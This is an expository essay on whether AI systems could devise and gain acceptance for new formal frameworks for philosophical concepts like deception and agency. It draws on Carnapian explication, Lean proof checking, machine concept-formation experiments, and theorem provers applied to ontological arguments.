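# Whether AI systems could produce new formal frameworks for philosophical questions, and have them recognized

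## What a formal framework is and how one can fail

A formal framework is a set of definitions and the mathematics they belong to. It lets people state precise questions about an informal concept, called the target concept, and then prove or compute the answers. Philosophers and economists have such a framework for common knowledge, the condition in which everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Specialists have no generally accepted framework for agency, value or deception. AI systems now prove famous open conjectures, which raises the question of whether one could supply a missing framework, and how anyone would know that it had.

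As a first attempt at defining deception, one could say that S deceives T if S causes T to believe something false. One could make this definition formal using a mathematical model of causes and some way to represent what T believes. But it would count some honest mistakes as deception, such as when S misreads a timetable and tells T that the train leaves at nine when it leaves at eight. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, avoids this problem by defining deception as, roughly, *intentionally* causing someone to have false beliefs. That definition excludes a moth whose bark-like wings fool birds, because the moth intends nothing, though a biologist may well want to call this deception. Whether the exclusion is a fault depends on what the definition is for.

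Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, name two ways a definition can fail to match its target concept. It overgenerates when it includes things outside the concept, as the crude definition does with the timetable, and undergenerates when it leaves out things inside it. A single definition can do both. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* criticizes a dictionary definition of lying, "to make a false statement with the intention to deceive". The definition is too narrow because it excludes someone who asserts a claim they believe is false but which happens to be true. It is too broad because it includes false statements meant to deceive someone about something other than what the speaker states, or to deceive an eavesdropper whom the speaker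 is not addressing.

### Carnap's criteria

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap put the replacement of inexact concepts by exact ones at the centre of his work, and from the 1940s he called it explication. An explication, in his sense, need not mean the same as the old concept. It has to do the old concept's work, or the part of that work that matters for the purpose at hand. His book *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) has four criteria for a good one, and among his examples is the step from *warmer*, as the skin judges it, to *temperature*. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson’s Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, works that example through all four:

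- Similarity: people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one, as the thing that feels warmer usually has the higher temperature.
- Exactness: explicit rules govern the new concept and connect it to a system of other concepts, and for temperature those rules refer to thermometers.
- Fruitfulness: the new concept helps people formulate many general statements, whether laws of nature or theorems of logic, and temperature appears in the ideal gas law.
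- Simplicity: the rules for using the concept, and the laws in which it figures, are no more complicated than they need to be.

All four come in degrees. Carnap also said that before any of them applies, whoever proposes an explication should explain informally which uses of the old word they have in mind, with examples of what they mean and what they don't. The logician Alfred Tarski, for instance, gave an exact account of "true" as it occurs in "true sentence", not as it occurs in "true friend". In 1990 John Etchemendy argued that Tarski's account of logical consequence fails to capture the intuitive notion, but he skipped this step and never said exactly what that notion was. Dutilh Novaes and Reck think that the debate suffered badly as a result.

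Carnap's treatment of confirmation is a good example of a successful explication. Scientists say that evidence confirms a hypothesis, but Carl Hempel observed in 1945 that ordinary reasoning about confirmation quickly leads to absurdity. Any evidence E supports the combined claim "E and H", where H is any unrelated hypothesis, because part of that claim is now known to be true. Whatever supports a claim surely supports what follows from it, and H follows from "E and H". So E supports H, which means that any evidence confirms any hypothesis.

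Carnap avoided the problem by distinguishing two concepts that had seemed to be one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* recounts. P(H) is the probability of H, and P(H | E) is its probability given E.

- E confirms H *absolutely* if P(H | E) is greater than some chosen threshold, say 0.9.
- E confirms H *incrementally* if P(H | E) > P(H).

Evidence can confirm a hypothesis in one sense but not the other. If new evidence lowers a hypothesis's probability from 0.99 to 0.95, it confirms the hypothesis absolutely but counts against it incrementally. The absurd argument fails because neither concept makes both of its steps correct. The first step is right about incremental confirmation, because learning E raises the probability of "E and H" (unless E was already certain or the combination impossible). The second step is right about absolute confirmation, because H is always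 at least as probable as "E and H". But it is wrong about incremental confirmation, since E can raise the probability of the combination without changing that of H.

### Where similarity and fruitfulness part

Carnap put fruitfulness ahead of similarity, writing that "considerable differences are permitted" between the exact concept and the everyday one. Everyday speakers once counted whales as fish. Zoologists built a different concept that excludes whales, which Carnap labelled *Piscis*, because many more general truths hold of the animals it covers. Dutilh Novaes and Reck argue that the conflict between similarity and fruitfulness goes deeper than an occasional compromise. If the exact concept matched the old one perfectly, people could learn nothing new from it, since what they learn comes from the mismatch. But without some match, there would be no reason to call it an account of the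 old concept. Dutilh Novaes and Reck call this the paradox of adequate formalization, while granting that one could describe it less dramatically as a trade-off.

How to balance similarity and fruitfulness depends on what one wants. Pinder, drawing on the philosopher Jonah Schupbach, distinguishes two purposes. Someone improving concepts for use in a science will put fruitfulness first and keep as much similarity as that allows, while someone trying to clarify an unclear concept will put similarity first and accept whatever fruitfulness they can get. Pinder adds that preferring fruitfulness is one way to choose among candidates that already do well enough on all four criteria, not a part of explication itself. In the case of deception, an engineer may be content with a quantity that predicts when a system will mislead its users, but a philosopher who asks whether a misleading truth is as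 bad as a lie needs something close to the ordinary notion.

### Strawson's objection

P. F. Strawson, a philosopher who worked by describing how people use ordinary concepts, thought that replacing an ordinary concept with an exact one often leaves the original question unanswered. He wrote in 1963 that offering the exact concept is "not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that they wish they understood the human heart. Carnap's own example also supports Strawson's point. The same water can feel warm to one person and cold to another, and people have wondered whether it is really warm, really cold, or neither. A thermometer measures the water's temperature but doesn't answer that question.

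Carnap replied that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language. Once people have a more precise language, a clearer question may replace the old one. Carnap saw no loss in this, since the old question came from how people had phrased it. Maher, who also defends explication, found this reply inadequate and offered another.

Pinder thinks readers have made Strawson's objection cruder than it was. On Pinder's reading, a philosophical problem typically starts from an argument that seems sound but has an unacceptable conclusion. For example, some dreams are indistinguishable from waking experience, so my present experience could be a dream, so I do not know that I am sitting in this chair. To solve the problem, one must show either where the argument fails or why its conclusion is acceptable, and then explain why it seemed otherwise. Replacing "know" with "assign a probability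 above 0.99" does neither by itself. It produces a true statement about probabilities but leaves the dream argument as puzzling as before.

By that standard, though, Carnap's work on confirmation does well. It locates the fault in the argument that everything confirms everything, and it explains that nobody noticed the fault because each step is true of something that people call confirmation. So some explications of philosophical concepts can meet the demand in Strawson's objection, and whether a given framework does depends on the question someone brought to it.

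Judging how faithful a formal definition is, meaning the degree to which it has the same content as the informal one, always depends partly on considerations outside the mathematics, so no proof inside the framework can settle it. The philosopher Howard Stein pointed out that when people ask whether one explication serves a purpose better than another, they have to ask it in a language other than that of the explications. Carnap also did not think there was a single correct explication to find.

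### Producing a framework and having it accepted

The question of whether AI could create a framework for deception combines three questions: whether an AI system can produce one at all, whether it would be any good, and whether anyone competent to use it would recognize it. A language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, code or proofs on request, can write definitions and a few theorems in a minute, so AI can produce a framework in at least a thin sense. Carnap's criteria and Strawson's objection bear on whether the framework is good. Recognition is separate from quality, because a good framework can go unread for decades and a poor one can catch on because it is easy to compute. Adoption is better evidence of recognition than publication is.

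Formal work can be correct and still go unused. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to write computer-checkable proofs of Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in higher dimensions. A team of mathematicians was already preparing its own version of the 8-dimensional result. The team found that cleaning up the generated code took more effort than it was worth, and discarded the code. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) cites this case to support the principle that a formal artifact is worth little if nobody uses it, even though the paper calls AI "remarkably good at proving theorems".

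Proving theorems inside a framework takes a different skill from originating one. Ruthenis tries to define the difference precisely in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, a prize-winning essay on automating philosophy. Let L stand for the many particular facts of some domain, and H for a small set of general concepts that summarize them. Once H is fixed, a person can reason from either one to the other, for example from a fault in a reactor's design to its effect on energy policy. This may take great intelligence, but it doesn't require new concepts. Ruthenis identifies philosophical reasoning with finding H when one has only L. Given a good H, the particulars are nearly independent of one another. For example, someone who knows what trees are like in general learns almost nothing about one tree from the leaf count of another. Atoms and molecules are such an H for chemistry,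 but the study of agency doesn't have one yet. Its researchers still dispute whether to start from an ideal maximizer of utility or from an agent's internal structure, and what the "values" of a realistic agent formally are.

Ruthenis suspects that finding H is the harder task and takes a search through many candidates, though the formal model behind this is tentative. Mathematicians report similar experiences. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes the second-best theorem of his career as "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminaries were right. Finding concepts and proving theorems are not fully separate, since a hard proof often needs new auxiliary concepts. But a mathematician who invents a concept to prove a given theorem can judge it by whether it helps with the proof, while someone who proposes a definition of agency has no such target to test it against.

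### What a proof checker can and cannot verify

As of December 2026, AI is very good at working inside frameworks. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). People had fixed its definitions long before, and whether an AI system can choose the definitions is a separate question.

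Alpöge released the proof as code for a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in principle do this by hand, but there are far too many steps. Lean is the checker that most mathematicians use. It comes with a large shared library of definitions and proved results called Mathlib, which Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives as the main reason to use Lean.

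A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line example. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A version written in Lean for all "natural numbers" is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this statement as well formed, but it would reject any attempted proof, which would expose the mistake. If a misstatement happened to be true, Lean would accept a valid proof of it and would not catch the mistake.

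This danger was small with the Riemann hypothesis because the formal statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. For deception, nobody has a vetted statement to compare against. If someone put the crude definition into Lean and described the misread timetable, they could prove that S deceived T, and Lean would accept every step.

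Checked proofs are therefore not enough to show that a machine has captured a concept. Experiments can show whether AI systems form new concepts at all, and critics can test a proposed definition against cases like the timetable and the moth. Agreement between people who formalized a concept by separate routes, called convergence, is also some evidence, though two copies of one language model may not be independent enough for their agreement to count. Theorems can reveal consequences of a definition that its author never foresaw. Further evidence comes from whether researchers use the framework in their own work and how journals and experts receive it.

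## Experiments in which AI systems form new mathematical concepts

Researchers have tested whether machines can invent definitions most directly in mathematics, where a program can compute examples of a new concept and a theorem prover can settle some claims about it. They usually give a system some elementary concepts, let it build others, and check whether it rediscovers ones that mathematicians already value, such as the prime numbers.

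### AM and the role of Lisp

Douglas Lenat wrote the first well-known program of this kind, AM, for a thesis at Stanford in 1976. *AM article for AI Handbook* (Lenat, 1979) describes how it worked. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and data structures, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was that if a concept has very few examples, a more general version might be more interesting. AM kept a ranked list of tasks and always took the top one. It computed examples and looked for patterns in them, but it could not prove anything.

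In one run, AM looked for numbers with very few divisors. It found none with zero divisors, one with a single divisor (the number 1), 24 with two and 11 with three. All the numbers with three divisors were perfect squares, so AM computed their square roots, and each root had exactly two divisors. AM then raised the interest rating of the concepts involved, and the person watching told it to rename "Numbers-with-2-divisors" as "Primes".

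In a couple of hours AM defined about 300 new concepts, about half of which were well known to mathematicians. It also conjectured that every number has a unique prime factorization, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture). Then it stalled, and it never mastered remainders or exponentiation. Its heuristics worked less well the further its concepts got from the ones it had started with.

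Critics asked how much of this AM had done itself. Ken Haase, who partly rebuilt the program at MIT, looked at how it had reached the natural numbers. AM had generalized "is the same list" to "has the same length". A heuristic called CANONIZE then standardized lists by replacing every element with the symbol T, so that any list of three things became T, T, T. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, points out that Lenat himself called these lists "Numbers", and so supplied the link between a row of Ts and the class of all collections of that size. CANONIZE also worked only once, because it could not operate on the concepts it produced.

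Lenat came to think that AM owed much of its success to the programming language Lisp. AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program and made new ones by editing the code, for example by composing two functions or removing an argument. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat concluded that these edits often produced useful mathematics only because Lisp has deep ties to mathematics. When he applied the same edits to heuristics, hoping the program would learn better ones, the results were almost always useless. He had to design a new language for heuristics before small changes to the code usually made sense. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown say such findings raise the question of "where the meaning really resides" in concepts that a machine discovers.

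AM's results still have some value, because it rated numbers with two divisors as interesting before anyone labelled them primes, using general rules that it also applied elsewhere. But Lenat's choice of language had made good concepts easy to find.

### Learning what is interesting

Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, built an environment called FERMAT in which researchers can study this kind of search with modern methods. FERMAT keeps a graph of definitions, conjectures and theorems, and each action adds to the graph or tries to settle a conjecture. Nine rules make new definitions out of old ones. For example, these steps lead from the successor function, which adds one to a number, to the primes:

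1. Repeating the successor function gives addition.
2. Repeating addition, starting from zero, gives multiplication.
3. Putting "there is a number such that" in front of multiplication gives "x divides y".
4. Counting the numbers that divide y gives the number of divisors of y.
5. Fixing that count at two gives the primes.

The remaining rules for definitions combine two definitions, put "for all" in front of one, set two variables equal, negate a definition, or turn an example into a constant. Four more rules produce conjectures that one definition implies another, that two are equivalent, that nothing satisfies a definition, or that only the members of a finite list do. The automatic prover Z3 then has two seconds to prove or refute each number-theory conjecture.

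The rules allow an enormous number of definitions, most of them dull, so the system chooses among them using an interestingness measure, a short program that scores any item in the graph. At each step the system picks some definitions, favouring those with high scores, and tries a random sample of the actions that apply to them. It then scores the results and adds one to the graph, again favouring high scores.

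Earlier researchers wrote such measures by hand, but Tsoukalas and colleagues evolved them with a method called EvoAbstract. A language model reads some of the best measures so far and writes new variants. FERMAT runs each variant and counts how many items on a list of targets it reaches, and the best variants become examples for the next round. Every eight rounds, the language model also extracts useful pieces of code from the best measures and puts them in a library for later variants to use. Without the library, the method is essentially the same as an earlier one called FunSearch.

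The targets were definitions, theorems and conjectures. Of these, 180 came from number theory, most of them from an introductory textbook, and 67 came from the theory of a finite field, a system of 27 elements that can be added, subtracted, multiplied and divided. The table gives the average number of targets the system reached in a one-minute run.

| Source of the measure | Number theory, starting from zero, successor and equality | Number theory, starting from basic arithmetic | Finite field |
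|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Best hand-written measure | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| Best of 64 written by GPT-4o without evolution | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

Evolution clearly helped, since both evolved methods, FunSearch and EvoAbstract, beat the best hand-written measure in every setting. That measure favoured concepts that took few steps to build. There is less evidence that EvoAbstract's library helped, because EvoAbstract beat FunSearch in only one setting, where its lead was small and its scores varied widely between runs. Starting from zero and the successor function, the evolved measures led the system to addition, multiplication, divisibility and the number of divisors. Starting from arithmetic, it also reached powers and primality. By the time it had defined the primes, the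 graph was so large that the system rarely did anything useful with them.

Even the best scores cover only a small part of the target list, and the list limits what they can show. Tsoukalas and colleagues chose targets that the system could build entirely from the supplied rules and starting concepts. They also used the same targets to select the measures during evolution and to score them at the end. A high-scoring measure was therefore selected for steering the system toward a particular textbook's contents. It might also give a high score to a good concept that no textbook contains, but this experiment could not detect that.

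### Two definitions of the Euler characteristic

In 1758 Leonhard Euler conjectured that every polyhedron with V vertices, E edges and F faces satisfies V − E + F = 2. A cube, for example, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, and a tetrahedron gives 4 − 6 + 4 = 2. Mathematicians later found counterexamples with holes. A polyhedron shaped like a picture frame gives 0, as does any other division of a torus, or ring-shaped surface. The quantity V − E + F is now called the Euler characteristic.

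A second definition of the Euler characteristic, which uses three whole numbers called Betti numbers, explains why holes matter. For a closed surface, b₀ is the number of separate pieces. If the surface is in one piece and has two distinct sides, b₁ is twice the number of holes and b₂ is 1. The Euler characteristic is b₀ − b₁ + b₂, which is 1 − 0 + 1 = 2 for the cube and 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 for the picture frame. The discovery that the two definitions agree, usually credited to Henri Poincaré, helped found modern topology.

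Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, tested whether a machine could formulate both definitions and find a connection between them. They divided each surface into triangles and described it with two matrices, one recording which vertices bound each edge and the other recording which edges bound each triangle. If r₁ and r₂ are the ranks of these matrices (the number of independent columns in each), then

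- b₀ = V − r₁
- b₁ = E − r₁ − r₂
- b₂ = F − r₂

Cutting each face of the cube along a diagonal adds 6 edges and 6 faces, so V − E + F = 8 − 18 + 12, which is still 2. The ranks are 7 and 11, so the Betti numbers are still 8 − 7 = 1, 18 − 7 − 11 = 0 and 12 − 11 = 1. The definitions always agree because the ranks cancel in b₀ − b₁ + b₂, leaving V − E + F.

The system has two agents, both trained by reinforcement learning, so they adjust their behaviour to earn more reward. The Conjecturing agent controls a program that fits formulas to data. The program first finds simple equations that hold for some of the surfaces, then joins them into a logical statement such as "if this equation holds, that one does not". The Skeptical agent decides how much weight each surface gets, so it can confront the Conjecturing agent with counterexamples. The system translates every statement into Lean and tries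 to prove it. A proof gives the Conjecturing agent its largest reward and the Skeptical agent an equal penalty. The Conjecturing agent also gets a small bonus for longer statements.

Neither agent gets a reward for mentioning the Euler characteristic or a Betti number, which makes the test more demanding than FERMAT's, where the reward was for reaching the targets. But the researchers still supplied a good deal. They let the formulas use the dimensions, ranks and nullities of the matrices (a nullity is the number of columns minus the rank), and they gave the prover the standard theorems connecting these quantities. In the simplest version, with only spheres and tori, they also gave it the fact that b₀ and b₂ were 1.

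Aggarwal and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The table gives the results for spheres and tori.

| Version | Statements containing V − E + F | Statements containing b₁ | Proved statements containing either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 2.47% | 5.67% | 12.72% |
| No reward for proofs | 2.44% | 3.24% | 7.02% |
| No Skeptical agent | 2.39% | 4.63% | 5.90% |
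| Formula fitting alone, without learning | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Formula fitting alone produced 750 statements and never found either concept, so the task wasn't trivial even with the right ingredients. Adding reinforcement learning enabled the system to find them sometimes. The reward for proofs and the Skeptical agent had almost no effect on how often V − E + F appeared, but they made b₁ more common, especially among the statements the system proved. That fits the history, in which Euler found V − E + F by looking at examples, while the Betti numbers came out of attempts to explain and prove the pattern.

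The statements are modest. One amounts to the claim that if V − E + F equals b₂, then b₀ equals b₁. Another is that if b₀ and b₂ are both 1 and b₁ is 0, then V − E + F is not 0. These connect the two definitions, and Aggarwal and colleagues count them as completing the task, but none of the nine statements they print is the general identity. The only one with the conclusion V − E + F = 2 is vacuous, since it requires b₁ to be both 0 and 2.

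The mathematician Michael Harris had proposed a similar challenge: give an AI system Euclid's axioms, let it make its own constructions, and see whether it rediscovers the Euler characteristic. Aggarwal and colleagues think they have essentially met it. Harris's version is harder, though, because the system must find a useful way to describe the shapes itself. The step from shapes to matrices was a breakthrough in its own right, and Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that it was hard to control for. Once the ranks are known, b₁ is one quantity minus another. As with AM's lists of Ts, it was also people who recognized the result as a concept. The system produced formulas containing the right combination of symbols, and the researchers identified that combination as a Betti number.

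### New concepts in the course of a proof

Mathematicians often invent a concept because they are stuck on a problem. *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (Asvin G., 2025, later revised) gives the example of trying to cover a chessboard with dominoes after two diagonally opposite corners have been removed, leaving 62 squares. Trying one arrangement after another reveals almost nothing. But no arrangement can work, because each domino covers one black and one white square, and the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

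In Asvin G.'s terms, a player who gets better at guessing which moves to try has acquired an *implicit* concept, while colouring is an *explicit* one, because it makes a new kind of step available. He suggests three ways in which machines might learn to create explicit concepts:

- They could look for similar passages in many proofs and turn what the passages share into a definition.
- Researchers could examine the internal workings of a neural network trained on proofs, and express as definitions the patterns it has learned to use.
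- Machines could design whole new systems of axioms and judge them by how much mathematics they make possible.

He describes all three as research programs, not working algorithms. EvoAbstract's library resembles the first, but EvoAbstract extracts shared code from the measures that guide the search and does not change the nine rules for making definitions.

Asvin G. also asked whether a 10,000-page AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be mathematics if it introduced no reusable ideas. People can now ask this about a real proof, since Alpöge and Claude have proved the hypothesis. If other mathematicians took a definition from an AI system's proof and used it for something else, that would be good evidence that the system had created a concept.

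Two results from 2026 hint that AI systems might form new mathematical concepts. Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve one of the more than 1,000 problems that Paul Erdős collected, and Nature reports that its strategy surprised specialists. A new strategy can become a concept if people find other uses for it, but the specialists' surprise doesn't show that they will. OpenAI's model disproved an Erdős conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The number theorist Arul Shankar, quoted by The Decoder, took this as evidence that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas". The ingenuity seems to lie in how the model used existing concepts, since Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the tools as not novel. Several experts told OpenAI that a proof of the conjecture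 would have been mathematically richer than a counterexample, because such proofs usually need new insights that apply to other problems.

It is also hard to tell from successes how often AI systems are inventive. Heise online's *Creative solution* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao warned of survivor bias, since people run these models on Erdős's problems thousands of times and the public hears only about the attempts that worked at least in part.

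### Concepts without a known answer

Experiments in which AI systems rediscover known mathematical concepts show that a machine can build valuable concepts when given a suitable starting point. They can also show which parts of the system's design help. Whether the same methods would work for the concept of agency depends on what the system would start from and how people would recognize a good result.

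Suppose someone built a version of FERMAT for agency. If it started from choices and utilities, most of the definitions it could easily reach would describe maximizers. If it started from a system's parts and the causal links between them, most would describe mechanisms. Researchers disagree about which of these to start from, so the builder's choice would settle part of the question before the search began. The route to a definition matters less in number theory. FERMAT can define an even number as one that two divides or as the double of some number, and a prover can confirm that these definitions are equivalent. Two definitions of agency might classify a thermostat differently, and a prover could not determine which was correct.

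Lenat's edits worked well on mathematical concepts but failed on heuristics until he designed a language suited to heuristics. The same problem could arise with agency, because nobody has a language for it in which small formal changes reliably produce sensible new concepts. Language models may be better placed than AM was, since they have learned from a great deal of human writing about agents and can at least start from the distinctions that people already draw.

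Judging the results would be harder still, because a new definition of agency would lack the record of more than a century of topology that supports V − E + F. Research on conjectures already faces a version of this problem. In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026) had AI agents map how the theorems in a field build on one another and then propose a new conjecture. There was no answer key, so they used three language models to compare these conjectures with those of agents that had not made a map. The models preferred the first group in 63% of the comparisons where they had a preference, but this could easily be chance when each of the 30 starting papers counts only once (p = 0.13). A mathematician on the team, who didn't know which method had produced which conjecture, preferred the first group for 8 papers out of 12. Such preferences are some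 evidence of quality, but much weaker evidence than finding a concept that later proved useful.

Language models also complicate rediscovery tests, because their training data usually includes texts about the concept in question. Aggarwal and colleagues largely avoided this problem because their conjectures came from a formula-fitting program that wasn't trained on text. To test a language model fairly, researchers could train one only on texts from before a concept appeared. For a philosophical concept such as common knowledge, they could check whether the model arrived at anything like the definition that philosophers and economists now use. This test still requires an accepted definition for comparison, which agency doesn't have.

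## What automated reasoning has contributed to formal philosophy

Philosophers have also used automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs, on theories that were already formal, and this work has changed some of those theories. In a small early result, Branden Fitelson and Edward Zalta used a prover to find an error in a theorem about Plato's Forms that a published paper had left as an exercise for readers (Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta 2019, *Computer Science and Metaphysics*). The best-documented later cases concern two arguments for the existence of God and a theory of abstract objects.

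### Anselm's ontological argument

In the eleventh century Anselm of Canterbury described God as that than which nothing greater can be conceived. He argued that God must exist in reality, since otherwise one could conceive of something greater. Paul Oppenheimer and Zalta put the argument into formal logic in 1991. In their version "there is an object" also covers objects that people merely think of, while "exists" means existing in reality. If a conceivable object is *unsurpassed* when nothing conceivable is greater than it, their three premises are:

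1. Of any two different objects, at least one is greater than the other.
2. There is an unsurpassed object.
3. If the unsurpassed object does not exist, then something conceivable is greater than it.

The first two premises imply that there is exactly one unsurpassed object, so the phrase "the unsurpassed object" refers to something. By the third premise, if that object didn't exist, something conceivable would be greater than it. But nothing conceivable is greater than an unsurpassed object, so that object exists.

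Oppenheimer and Zalta later gave these premises to the theorem prover Prover9, which found a proof that used only the third. They reported the result in *A Computationally-Discovered Simplification of the Ontological Argument* (2011), writing in the abstract that Prover9 had "discovered a simpler valid argument".

Paweł Garbacz's "PROVER9's Simplification Explained Away" (2012) pointed out mistakes in Oppenheimer and Zalta's encoding of the ontological argument. In *A Computational Implementation of the Ontological Argument (Corrected)* (2017), they accept that the encoding was faulty. Prover9 has no symbol for "the", so they had to translate it, and they used one formula for two different claims. They also defined God with an axiom stating that *g* is the unsurpassed object. Every name in Prover9 refers to something, so this axiom already implies that there is exactly one unsurpassed object,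 which the first two premises were meant to establish. With a better encoding, Prover9 needs all three premises.

Prover9's output still led Oppenheimer and Zalta to a one-premise argument of their own, which they continue to regard as valid. It relies on a rule of their logic that a simple statement about "the so-and-so" is true only if there is such a thing:

1. Suppose the unsurpassed object does not exist.
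2. By the third premise, something conceivable is greater than the unsurpassed object.
3. Step 2 can be true only if there is such a thing as the unsurpassed object.
4. But then nothing conceivable is greater than it, which contradicts step 2.

The third premise can be true only if there is an unsurpassed object, so someone who doubts that there is one has no reason to accept the premise. According to Vestrucci's *Artificial Intelligence and in God's Existence* (2022), Oppenheimer and Zalta themselves concluded that, without independent support for this premise, the simplified argument "fails to demonstrate that God exists". In *On Anselm's Ontological Argument in Proslogion II* (2022), they answered their critics and defended a refined version, whose third premise is that for *any* object, if it is unsurpassed and does not exist, then something conceivable is greater than it. This would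 be true even if there were no unsurpassed objects, so the refined argument needs the other two premises again.

Prover9 found a proof that did not use all the premises, and people worked out why the others were unnecessary. Vestrucci, who writes on the philosophy of religion, thinks the program was necessary for finding the problem with the third premise. That may be too strong, since a person could have found it by asking what the premise implies if nothing is unsurpassed. But Oppenheimer and Zalta say the output showed a connection they had not seen.

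### Gödel's ontological argument

The logician Kurt Gödel wrote a different argument for God's existence in 1970. It uses modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, and treats some properties as "positive". One property *entails* another if, necessarily, everything that has the first has the second. Three of Gödel's axioms matter here:

- Of any property and its negation, exactly one is positive.
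- Any property that a positive property entails is also positive.
- Necessary existence is positive.

Gödel defined an *essence* of x as a property that entails every property x has. Something has *necessary existence* if, for each of its essences, there must be something that has that essence.

Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo set out to check the argument by computer. In 2014 Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, in *Automating Gödel's Ontological Proof of God's Existence with Higher-order Automated Theorem Provers*, reported a computer proof of the conclusion. They had used a version by the logician Dana Scott, who had changed the definition of essence while transcribing Gödel's notes. When they tried Gödel's own wording, a prover called Leo-II derived a contradiction, the subject of *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* (Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, 2016).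 It arises as follows:

1. Take a property that nothing could have, such as being different from oneself. It entails every property, because there could never be a counterexample. By Gödel's definition, it is therefore an essence of everything.
2. If anything had necessary existence, there would have to be something different from itself. That is impossible, so nothing could have necessary existence.
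3. Necessary existence is therefore another property that nothing could have, so it entails every property, including its own negation.
4. Since necessary existence is positive, its negation must be positive too. But only one of them can be.

Scott had added the requirement that an essence of x must be a property that x has. Nothing is different from itself, so being different from itself is no longer an essence of anything, and the first step fails. Gödel had included the same requirement in an earlier draft, so he may have left it out by accident in 1970.

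Leo-II's contribution was to try the property of being different from oneself. Kirchner and colleagues call this "blind-guessing", because Leo-II has a rule for trying properties that nothing in the problem suggests. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo then turned Leo-II's proof into an explanation people could follow.

Logicians disagree about how much the discovery matters. In a 2022 mailing-list thread titled *Odifreddi*, Timothy Chow called the flaw "a minor, fixable bug", and Benzmüller (2022) replied that as far as he knew nobody had noticed it before Leo-II. Both points seem right. Scott's repair adds one clause and was already in use, but people had studied Gödel's argument for decades without seeing that it needed repair.

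Provers also confirmed the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel's older objection that Gödel's axioms imply that every truth is necessary, a result called modal collapse. Scott's repair does not prevent this. If it is raining, for example, a God-like being has the property of being such that it is raining, and its essence entails all its properties. Since something necessarily has that essence, it is necessarily raining.

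C. Anthony Anderson and Melvin Fitting had each changed the argument to avoid this result. Researchers compared their versions using ultrafilters. An ultrafilter is, roughly, a consistent way of choosing between each set and its complement. The computer proofs showed that in both versions the positive properties form an ultrafilter, once one replaces each property with the fixed set of things that have it. The researchers thought of using ultrafilters themselves, then used the programs to prove what followed.

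This link led to a simpler theory. In *A (Simplified) Supreme Being Necessarily Exists, says the Computer* (2020), Benzmüller changed some of Gödel's premises, dropped others, and used provers to test what remained. *A Simplified Variant of Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2022) presents a version that avoids modal collapse and doesn't use essence or necessary existence. Its abstract describes this version as a "side result" of experiments in simplifying the theory. In *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument*, Benzmüller leaves it to theologians and philosophers to decide whether this version is also a better argument for God's existence.

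### A paradox in object theory

Zalta's object theory is a general theory of abstract objects, including numbers, possible worlds and fictional characters. It distinguishes two ways an object can relate to a property. A real detective *exemplifies* being a detective, while Sherlock Holmes only *encodes* it, because the stories describe him as one. Holmes does exemplify being a fictional character. In this theory, for any condition on properties, there is an abstract object that encodes exactly the properties that meet it.

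This principle leads to a paradox if every description counts as a property. Let K be the property of encoding some property that one doesn't exemplify, and let *a* be the abstract object that encodes K and nothing else. If *a* exemplifies K, then it encodes a property that it doesn't exemplify. That property can only be K, so *a* doesn't exemplify K. But if *a* doesn't exemplify K, then it encodes a property it doesn't exemplify, so it does exemplify K. Philosophers had known about this paradox for decades, and Zalta had blocked it by forbidding any mention of encoding in definitions of properties.

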